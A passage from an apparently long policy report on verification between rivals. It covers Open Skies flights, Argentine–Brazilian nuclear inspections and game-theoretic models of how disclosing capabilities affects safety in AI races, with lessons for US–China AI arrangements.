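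Even in Zelikow's version, American boasting played a part. On 12 May Khrushchev spent hours with Kennedy's press secretary and was furious about an article by Stewart Alsop, a journalist the administration had used to publicise American nuclear superiority and its readiness to escalate over Berlin. By Khrushchev's own account, he came up with the Cuban plan the following week. He wanted the Americans to feel vulnerable too. This episode is better evidence than the Gilpatric speech that public claims of superiority provoked him, because it happened much closer to when he came up with the plan.

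On balance, the evidence suggests that exposing Soviet weakness contributed to the Cuban deployment but was probably not enough to cause it on its own. The case also involves a particular kind of exposure, in which Washington learned of the weakness through espionage, announced it in public and combined the announcement with a threat. An exchange of the kind Eisenhower had proposed would have given Moscow something in return and might have spared both sides years of false alarm. But it would also have revealed which side was weaker, and that side would still have had reason to look for a quick remedy.

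### The 1992 treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It took effect on 1 January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it, and eventually had 34 members. Their territory ran from Vancouver east to Vladivostok, and they could not use secrecy as a reason to close any part of it to observation flights.

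Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year, called its passive quota. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Britain, France, Germany and several other large countries, and 2 for Portugal. A member could not fly more missions abroad than its passive quota, or use more than half of its own flights on one country. These rules limited how much a large alliance could concentrate on one member, though NATO countries together could still fly far more missions over Russia than Russia flew over any one of them.

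A flight followed a fixed timetable. Suppose that the observing country gave notice at noon on a Monday.

1. The host had 24 hours to acknowledge the notice. It could insist on providing the aircraft itself, as Russia sometimes did, in which case the visitors flew aboard the host's plane.
2. The visitors could arrive at noon on Thursday, 72 hours after giving notice. If they brought their own aircraft, the host's experts could inspect it and its cameras for hidden equipment.
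3. The visitors then handed over their intended route. If they did so at 8 a.m. on Friday, they could take off at 8 a.m. on Saturday. The host could ask for changes on grounds of flight safety, but not to keep them away from a sensitive base.
4. Officers from both countries flew on the mission and watched the cameras being used. The visitors had to finish by noon on Monday, 96 hours after they arrived.
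5. Both countries received the images, and any other member could buy a copy.

The host in this example had five days' notice of the visit, but only one day's notice of where the visitors would look. That was enough time to drive a missile launcher into a shed, but dispersing a division or hiding an airfield would have been much harder.

The treaty also restricted what the cameras could see. Photographs could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres, which is good enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to study a weapon's design. Infrared sensors could resolve 50 centimetres and radar three metres. Members enforced the limit on photographs mainly through altitude. For a given camera, the smallest visible detail grows roughly in proportion to the height of the aircraft, so the minimum height is

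minimum height = test height × (30 cm ÷ smallest detail visible from the test height).

If a camera could make out details of 20 centimetres from 2,000 metres, the aircraft carrying it had to fly at 3,000 metres or higher. Experts from other members could check the camera's resolution beforehand by flying it over marked targets on the ground. The cap on resolution let hosts judge in advance how much they would reveal, which they could not have done under Eisenhower's plan for unlimited photography.

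### The flights and the quarrels

Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020. The United States flew over Russia far more often than the reverse. For most of that time the system worked without much public notice, and the disputes were about access to particular places.

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014, after a long Polish flight zigzagged over it and disrupted civilian air traffic, Russia limited Open Skies flights there to 500 kilometres. The United States regarded this as a violation and responded in 2017 by restricting Russian flights, including over Hawaii. Russia also barred flights within ten kilometres of its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway parts of Georgia. The treaty required aircraft to stay that far from the border of a non-member, and Russia, unlike almost every other country, treated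 both as independent states. Georgia responded by refusing Russian missions. In 2018 the dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented the members from agreeing on quotas, and regular flights stopped for the year.

In September 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian mission fly over a large military exercise, saying the flight would be unsafe. The refusal was potentially more serious than the Kaliningrad limit, since a large exercise can conceal preparations for an attack. But a few months later Russia allowed a longer flight over Kaliningrad, which suggests at least some of these disputes could be negotiated.

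The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and withdrew that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russia's restrictions on flights. He also accused Russia of using its images to plan attacks on American and European infrastructure with conventional missiles. Khrushchev had made a similar complaint about the United States in 1955. Russia had its own spy satellites, so the flights could have added only modestly to what it already knew about fixed targets.

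Most of America's European allies wanted to keep the treaty. After the American withdrawal, neither the United States nor Russia could fly over the other, but the United States might still have seen pictures that its allies took of Russia. Russia asked the allies to guarantee that they would not share these images with the United States, and was not satisfied with their replies. It announced its own departure in January 2021 and left on 18 December. The remaining members could then fly only over one another.

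### What aircraft added to satellites

Most of the pictures repeated what the United States already had, so the flights added little to what it knew about Russian bases. American spy satellites could see finer detail than the treaty allowed, crossed Russia every day and needed no permission. The United States announced its flights days ahead but not its satellite passes, although Russia could often predict those.

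Most members of the Open Skies Treaty had no reconnaissance satellites. The treaty let them photograph Russian forces themselves instead of depending on what the United States chose to share. Aircraft could also fly below high cloud, and their crews could choose the route and time of day, while a satellite has to follow its orbit.

Open Skies images were also easier to use in an argument because they were not secret among the members. Eisenhower could not answer people who believed in the missile gap without exposing the U-2. Under Open Skies, the country being photographed had inspected the camera, had its officers on board and had a copy of the photograph, so it could hardly call the photograph a forgery. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several allies flew an extra mission over Ukraine at Ukraine's request.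 They could have photographed the area from space, but the flight's main purpose was to show support publicly.

Some of these advantages had shrunk by the time the treaty broke down. Commercial satellites could by then resolve about 30 centimetres, and governments and newspapers could buy and publish the images without Russia's consent. But satellites could not replace a country's consent to being observed, or the hours that officers from rival countries spent checking the same equipment and flying the same route. It is hard to measure how much reassurance that gave, and it evidently did not prevent the wider deterioration in relations. Neither aircraft nor satellites could see inside a building, which matters even more for an AI data centre than for an airfield.

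The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990 and last fully revised in 2011, relied on notifications and visits on the ground. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchanged figures on their forces every year and gave 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. Above 13,000 troops they had to invite observers. Each country also had to accept visits to check its figures and up to three inspections a year of areas where others suspected notifiable activity. However, exercises called without warning to the troops involved needed no advance notice, and a government could divide a large exercise into smaller ones on paper to stay below the thresholds. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise of 2017, just below the threshold for observers, and Western governments thought the real number was far higher. Early in 2022, when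 Russia had well over 100,000 troops around Ukraine, it turned down inspections, citing the pandemic. Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to demand an explanation, but Russia did not answer and stayed away from the meeting that followed. The procedure required a reply but gave Ukraine no way to compel one. By then newspapers around the world had published commercial satellite pictures of the Russian camps, and the American government was warning publicly that Russia could invade at any time, which it did on 24 February.

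## Argentina and Brazil open their nuclear programmes to each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil let each other inside their most sensitive nuclear plants, the kind of building that Open Skies aircraft could only photograph from above. Both countries were still free to make material for a bomb at the time, and they accepted binding limits several years later.

Both countries were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same technology can produce fuel for either. Neither country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which all but five members agree not to have nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic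 Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their nuclear material. They had also not fully joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. According to the Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, both could in theory have built nuclear devices without breaking any commitment.

### Advance notice

From 1967 to 1979 the two countries quarrelled over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay planned on the Paraná river just upstream of Argentina. After they settled the dispute, their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in May 1980. Argentina lent Brazil uranium, and a Brazilian factory made part of the pressure vessel for an Argentine reactor. These details come from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), which draws on interviews with former officials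 from both countries, conducted with declassified documents at hand.

Neither government told the other about its enrichment work. Argentina began work on a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia in 1978, after the United States refused to supply fuel for research reactors. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international relations for Argentina's atomic energy commission, recalled that even he did not know about the plant at first. When an American official came to look, the commission camouflaged everything and gave him a sham tour.

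On 18 November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium. Its president had written to Brazil's president beforehand, and Ornstein said that Brazil learned of it before the United States did. The letter soon leaked to the newspaper Folha de São Paulo, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a bomb.

The news surprised Brazilian officials, but a diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it could not power enrichment on a significant scale. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through membranes and consumes a great deal of power. Argentina would have learned much less about Brazil's programme from the same method, because Brazil was developing centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed and need only a small fraction of the electricity. Similarly, analysts who estimate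 the size of an AI project from its power supply could underestimate it if the rival has found more efficient methods.

Mallea and colleagues find that, despite the advance notice, Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its own enrichment effort, which then consisted of eight working centrifuges.

### Visits without limits

Raúl Alfonsín, a civilian, became president of Argentina in December 1983. In 1985, José Sarney became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades. That May, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, Argentina proposed mutual inspections and a joint renunciation of "peaceful nuclear explosions". These were blasts for purposes such as civil engineering, but the devices would also work as bombs. Brazil's foreign ministry had suggested the same renunciation a year earlier, but withdrew the idea for lack of support at home.

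Brazil declined the inspections. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat then on its National Security Council, recalled that several agencies were competing for control of the nuclear programme and that the head of the nuclear commission wanted to settle this first. In September, newspapers quoted Brazil's army minister as favouring a bomb. In October, a Brazilian military aircraft left its planned route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

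Alfonsín and Sarney still met at Foz do Iguaçu that November, and agreed on a working group that would first meet within 120 days. The countries' UN ambassadors circulated the presidents' declaration in *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives* (Muñiz and Maciel, 1986). In it, the presidents repeated a commitment to develop nuclear energy solely for peaceful purposes, but both governments still counted some nuclear explosions as peaceful, so the commitment ruled out little.

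The openness then grew in steps.

| Date | What the two sides revealed | Limits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Argentine experts visit a nuclear research institute in São Paulo | None |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu | None |
| September 1987 | Brazil gives advance notice that it can enrich uranium | None |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Brazil's enrichment plant at Aramar | None |
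| November 1988 | Sarney visits Argentina's Ezeiza plant, built to extract plutonium from used fuel | None jointly; Brazil's new constitution bans non-peaceful uses |
| November 1990 | The two sides agree to exchange lists of facilities and nuclear material | A pledge to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force |
| July 1991 | The two sides agree to create a joint inspectorate | A ban on making, testing or using nuclear weapons |

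A president on a tour can't verify much, and Ornstein said that the visitors didn't understand many of the technical explanations. But Sarney's party at Pilcaniyeu included about a hundred people, and specialists from the two nuclear commissions also exchanged visits. Hosts let them see enough to judge a plant's size and capacity but withheld details of how they made the equipment. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised against inviting Alfonsín in return because he feared, correctly, that one visit would bring pressure for more.

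Hosts also chose which sites to show. In August 1986 Folha revealed that Brazil had drilled deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, a remote air force site, apparently for a nuclear test. The exchanges between the two countries had not uncovered them. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Ornstein said that Argentine specialists had doubts about this explanation but saw no sign of an imminent test, and Alfonsín's government decided not to make a public fuss.

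Rubens Ricupero, who carried Sarney's letter about enrichment to Buenos Aires in 1987, thought Brazil's success made an agreement easier. He said Brazilians would have resisted one as long as they believed they were behind, but now "it was as if we had tied the game". If the gap between the two countries had been wide, they might not have gone beyond diplomatic courtesies.

### How the joint inspectorate works

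The new presidents of Argentina and Brazil, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, met at Foz do Iguaçu on 28 November 1990 and approved a common system of nuclear accounting. Their declaration, which Burns (1990) sent to American nuclear regulators in *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, gave the two governments 45 days, until 12 January 1991, to exchange lists of all their nuclear facilities, declare their stocks of nuclear material and inspect each other's central records.

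In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they also agreed not to test, use or manufacture nuclear weapons. They gave up peaceful nuclear explosions too, although Ornstein described this as an indefinite moratorium. ABACC began work in July 1992. According to *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999), the two countries modelled it on Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, and based it on the idea of "neighbors watching neighbors". Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's plants in ABACC's name. The IAEA also inspects, under a four-party agreement that took effect on 4 March 1994 (IAEA 1995).

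The inspectors' basic tool is a material balance. Each plant keeps records of its nuclear material, which inspectors compare with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 548 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 2 kg. They also need to know how much missing uranium would be dangerous. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA uses a threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly enough for a first bomb.

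The system has lasted. ABACC reports that it completed all its planned inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, which led the United States and Russia to halt their New START inspections.

### The covered centrifuges

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and had hidden parts of the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said the centrifuges were up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design. It offered instead to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the surrounding area.

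This was a serious offer, because uranium-235 that goes into a plant has to come out again. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and declares 100 kg of fuel enriched to 4 per cent, containing 4 kg. The 900 kg of waste should then contain 3.1 kg, or 0.34 per cent. If inspectors measure only 0.25 per cent, the waste contains 2.25 kg and 0.85 kg is missing. They can work this out without seeing the centrifuges. However, the sums would still balance if the operator ran undeclared uranium through hidden pipes, so the inspectors had good reason to want to see the pipework.

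Some outsiders suspected that Brazil was hiding more than trade secrets. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was probably hiding where the design came from, since inspectors might recognise technology from Urenco, a European enrichment company. An AI laboratory that had stolen a rival's methods would have a similar reason to keep inspectors away from its code.

That October Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels, and the IAEA accepted an inspection plan soon afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes an apparent compromise in which Brazil could cover the bearings, the part it considered most valuable, in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA planned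 extra surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the machines. The plant opened in May 2006. Inspectors of AI facilities might agree to similar compromises, such as testing a model without seeing its weights.

### Did openness lead to the limits?

The visits and the limits had at least one direct link. During Alfonsín's visit to Aramar, the 1985 working group became a permanent committee, which designed the accounting system on which ABACC is based. By 1990 the officials involved had been meeting for four years, so Collor and Menem could approve a finished plan. Former officials at the workshop Doyle summarises also believed that mutual inspections had gradually broken down suspicion.

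Argentina and Brazil accepted limits largely for reasons other than this openness. Brazil's foreign ministry had proposed giving up nuclear explosions before either country showed the other its enrichment work. By the late 1980s both economies were in crisis, and finance ministries complained that the nuclear programmes used up money and put off foreign investors. Mallea and colleagues consider this argument relevant to the ban that Brazil's lawmakers wrote into the 1988 constitution. Menem's ministers badly wanted better relations with the United States. According to Doyle, the United States, Canada and Germany kept their nuclear export controls after ABACC opened because Argentina and Brazil had not yet accepted IAEA safeguards on all their facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

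Earlier outside pressure, in the form of American fuel restrictions, had pushed Argentina into secret enrichment. It also gave Argentina and Brazil a shared grievance, which made it easier for them to work together. Mutual inspection was appealing partly because it might reassure the world without giving the IAEA access everywhere. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had suggested such a scheme in 1977. Argentina was interested, but Brazil's foreign ministry rejected it immediately.

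Argentina and Brazil began opening their nuclear programmes under military rule, when generals signed the 1980 agreement and a military government sent the 1983 letter. The return to civilian rule sped up the opening. Alfonsín and Sarney went much further than the generals had, partly because cooperation between the two countries strengthened them against their own armed forces.

Argentina and Brazil did not fear each other very much, and this probably mattered most. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 and fought Britain in 1982, when Brazil supported its claim to the Falkland Islands. Neither Argentina nor Brazil seriously expected the other to have a bomb soon. This helps to explain why the overflight and the shafts did so little damage. However, the evidence comes mainly from former officials, and Mallea and colleagues warn that they tended to remember the process as smoother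 than it was. Castro Neves recalled a Brazilian air force minister who proposed setting off a nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before civilian rule began, although Brazil lacked the means. Squassoni and Fite report that in 2005 Sarney confirmed that the Brazilian military had once sought nuclear weapons to counter Argentina.

Openness seems to have kept a fairly mild rivalry from getting worse and to have produced an inspection system. Economic and diplomatic pressure then made the limits attractive. Governments that want limits should not count on verification alone to bring them about.

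### What an AI arrangement could copy

The United States and China could easily copy the practice of giving advance notice. Either could tell the other about a major new AI capability a few days before announcing it, without revealing much that is secret. They could also set up a permanent committee with fixed meeting dates, so that they keep talking when relations are temporarily bad. A joint inspectorate could let each side's own experts examine the other's facilities, since a government may trust a report from its own engineers more than one from a neutral agency.

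Washington and Beijing would start from a much more hostile relationship than Argentina and Brazil did, with more valuable secrets to protect. No stronger outside power is pressing them to reassure the world. More than ten years passed between Argentina's letter and the start of full IAEA safeguards, and Washington and Beijing may not have that long.

Above all, AI has no equivalent of uranium. Removing uranium from a store reduces the stock by a measurable amount, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Inspectors can count chips, but chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. At Resende, inspectors could leave the centrifuges partly covered only because they could measure the uranium that passed through them. AI also has no counterpart to the 25 kg threshold, because algorithmic progress would soon make any fixed amount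 of compute out of date.

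## Formal models of what rivals do when they know who is ahead

Argentina and Brazil seem to have grown less suspicious as they learned more about each other's nuclear plants. Khrushchev reacted very differently when the United States exposed his shortage of missiles. Game theorists' models of technology races help explain when knowing a rival's position makes a race safer and when it makes it more dangerous. The danger in these models is an accident that harms everyone, such as a country losing control of a powerful AI system it built in a hurry. The models do not include preventive attacks.

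### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill and resources. Chance sets it, and every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, is equally likely.
- µ (the Greek letter mu) measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, a weak team can beat a strong one by skimping on safety.
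- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If e, the enmity between teams, is 0.5, a disaster is twice as bad as losing to a rival whose AI works, because it lowers the team's payoff by 1 instead of 0.5.

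Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead in time is easy to convert into a capability gap. If taking full precautions would delay a project by ten months compared with taking none, a three-month lead is a capability gap of 0.3.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They calculate it for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own (private information) and teams that know everyone's (public information).

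### When both sides know the gap

With two teams and public information, the answer takes only a few lines. Call the gap Δ and suppose that the leader chooses safety S. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below S − Δ, so it compares two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, its AI works with probability just under S − Δ, and it expects about S − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability S, and the laggard expects (1 − e)S.

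The laggard gains by overtaking if

S − Δ > (1 − e)S, which simplifies to S > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be no safer than Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. Since safety cannot exceed 1,

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and gap ÷ enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. The risk of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety. A gap of 0.3 gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
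|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just under 0.3 to overtake, and would then expect a payoff of about 0.3. It expects the same payoff from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain, however low the enmity.

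### When each side knows only its own position

A team that knows only its own capability can't adjust its safety level to the gap between the teams. In a two-team race, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway. If the teams don't know even their own capability, both choose µ/(2e), again up to 1.

The following table compares two races with the same leader, setting both µ and enmity to 1.

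| Capabilities | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 50% | 55% | 90% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 20% |

Disclosing capabilities makes the close race much more dangerous and the lopsided one much safer. With these settings, disclosure raises the risk whenever the laggard has more than half the leader's capability, which happens exactly half the time.

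Two governments deciding whether to exchange information would not yet know which race they were in. They would care about the average risk, which the paper's formulas also give:

| Enmity | µ | Average risk, no information | Average risk, private | Average risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

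Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The third row is an exception, and they acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when enmity and µ are both low. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. Above that, private information is safer. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Under public information, the winner cuts corners if the teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², but the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

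Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout, but it is not an option for governments, which already know what their own laboratories can do. A verification agreement would move two states from private to public information. In the table, the effect of that change on average risk ranges from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 8.

### Allowing for luck

The team with the best score always wins in Armstrong's model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They add a quantity called decisiveness, m, which measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

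1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d)).

If m is 0, each side is equally likely to win the race. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 99 per cent of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

Luck makes a close race less deadly. Take two equally capable states that both choose safety s and know that they are level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it wins half the time anyway, and its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when

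s = 2 ÷ (m × e), up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1, the states that are level run an 80 per cent risk of disaster when m is 10, a 50 per cent risk when m is 4 and no risk when m is 2 or less. In Armstrong's model, disaster is certain in the same race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure has two opposing effects. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or they may learn that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness (m) is low, because a small cut in safety then only slightly improves the chance of winning. In their simulation, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6 and private information is safer above that. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Disclosure does not always do much harm in a highly decisive race, though. For the same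 µ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas, which assume perfect decisiveness, give an average risk of about 49.5 per cent whether information is public or private.

Decisiveness can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission at the time. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it increased its spending enormously. This suggests that states should exchange information early, while nobody knows which research will succeed, and be more wary of it near the end.

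The paper suggests that states which expect rapid progress probably also consider the race decisive. When it was written, experts in a survey gave even odds that AI would surpass people at every job by 2060. Many forecasts are now far shorter, so by the paper's indicator AI has moved closer to the conditions in which disclosure is dangerous.

Their historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. They suggest credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American build-up during the missile gap. But by their own figures, the United States had only 40 missiles in 1961, when it learned it was far ahead, and built most of its force afterwards. Sputnik fits better, because the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated a small lead and the United States hurried its own satellite programme, launching four months later.

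A large gap may also fail to make bitter enemies more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a larger gap raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low.

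### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race by giving it knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution* they model two states over an unlimited number of rounds. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be the one that yields "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later round, and the loser pays a cost.
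3. The state with more knowledge decides whether to give some of it to the other.

The deal requires the laggard to stop its research. In return, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. Because the deal restricts the laggard's research, it goes further than verification alone.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries because it no longer fears defeat. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are so valuable that the laggard would keep researching however far behind it fell. If discoveries are worth less, a laggard that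 is far behind either accepts a deal or gives up without one.

Lower stakes can make the deal harder to reach. In the example, a round of research lowers a player's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by 4 in every later round. If losing lowers it by only 1 per round, the leader refuses to share whatever the gap, because it no longer fears a race enough.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes fails where sharing knowledge would work. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the money at the outset. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to the leader to threaten to resume racing.

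The deal does not always need good monitoring. Stafford and Trager also model a laggard that can do research in secret and a leader that can hide its discoveries, and find that some deals still hold in each case. For example, if transformative AI is probably far off, the laggard would spend more on secret research than it can expect to gain.

Their main historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the option of building a bomb. Several of those countries could have built one within a decade, so the United States and the Soviet Union had reason to make concessions. China would be a more difficult partner. Its AI developers are close behind the Americans, so it probably resembles the laggard that is one discovery behind and prefers to race.

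### Knowing whether a rival has slowed down

Each team in Armstrong's model makes a single choice. Stafford and Trager argue that such models miss one of the main benefits of information. States that deal with each other repeatedly can use it to reward restraint and punish cheating.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this benefit in a race between two companies. The further the leading company pushes the technology, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Eventually the risk outweighs the profit from going further, and each would stop if the other did. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and follow. If they find out too slowly, the two companies can keep each other racing until disaster, because neither will stop first if its rival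 would stay ahead for too long before responding.

When the companies trust each other only moderately, slightly faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop early, because it tempts each company to wait until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection can restore the agreement.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies hide new capabilities until they release them. A longer delay before release lets a company build a larger secret lead before its rival can react, which makes it harder for both to keep to a slow pace. Both papers model companies but suggest that their results may apply to the United States and China. If so, the timing of an exchange matters as much as its accuracy. Yearly declarations could reveal that a race is close, which may increase the danger, but arrive too late for one state to respond to another's pause.

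Even if Washington and Beijing exchanged only safety information, they might not avoid the harmful effects of disclosure, because a safety warning can also signal progress. In Ding's model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory finds verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous ability and can warn the public so that others can protect themselves. Dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor that reads the warning infers that the laboratory has probably made progress. In Ding's main numerical example, the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of public warnings. Laboratories with more advanced projects have more to lose from this, so they withhold their evidence more often.

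Adding a confidential channel to the people who can fix the problem reduces the figure to 8 per cent. But governments can't use this remedy when they want to warn the rival itself. Ding also notes that the effect reverses if the leader is too far ahead to catch, since news of its progress then discourages the competitor. As evidence that companies react to such news, he cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

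### How well the assumptions fit the United States and China

Disclosure does the most harm if the first to finish wins everything. A Lowy Institute commentary places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that the contest is a race. So far no American lead has shut Chinese developers out, which suggests there is no single finish line. That could change if one side uses AI to automate enough of its research to pull away from the other.

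Enmity between the two governments is hard to estimate because the model defines it relative to their fear of disaster. If leaders thought losing control of AI would be ten times as bad as losing to the rival, enmity would be 0.1. A gap of 0.1 would then be enough for complete safety, but a gap of 0.03 would still leave a 70 per cent risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

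Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result when leaders fear catastrophe enough. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and worry more about losing than about catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, each may prefer to pause as long as the other does too. Reliable information about the rival's conduct would then be valuable. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, even doubts that going fast clearly serves a competitor's own interests.

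The models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu assume that cutting safety speeds up progress at a fixed rate, but nobody has a reliable figure for that rate in AI. If full precautions delayed a project by three months instead of ten, a three-month lead would be a gap of 1, and the leader could be completely safe at any level of enmity. Even an inspector who measured the lead perfectly would not know which case applied.

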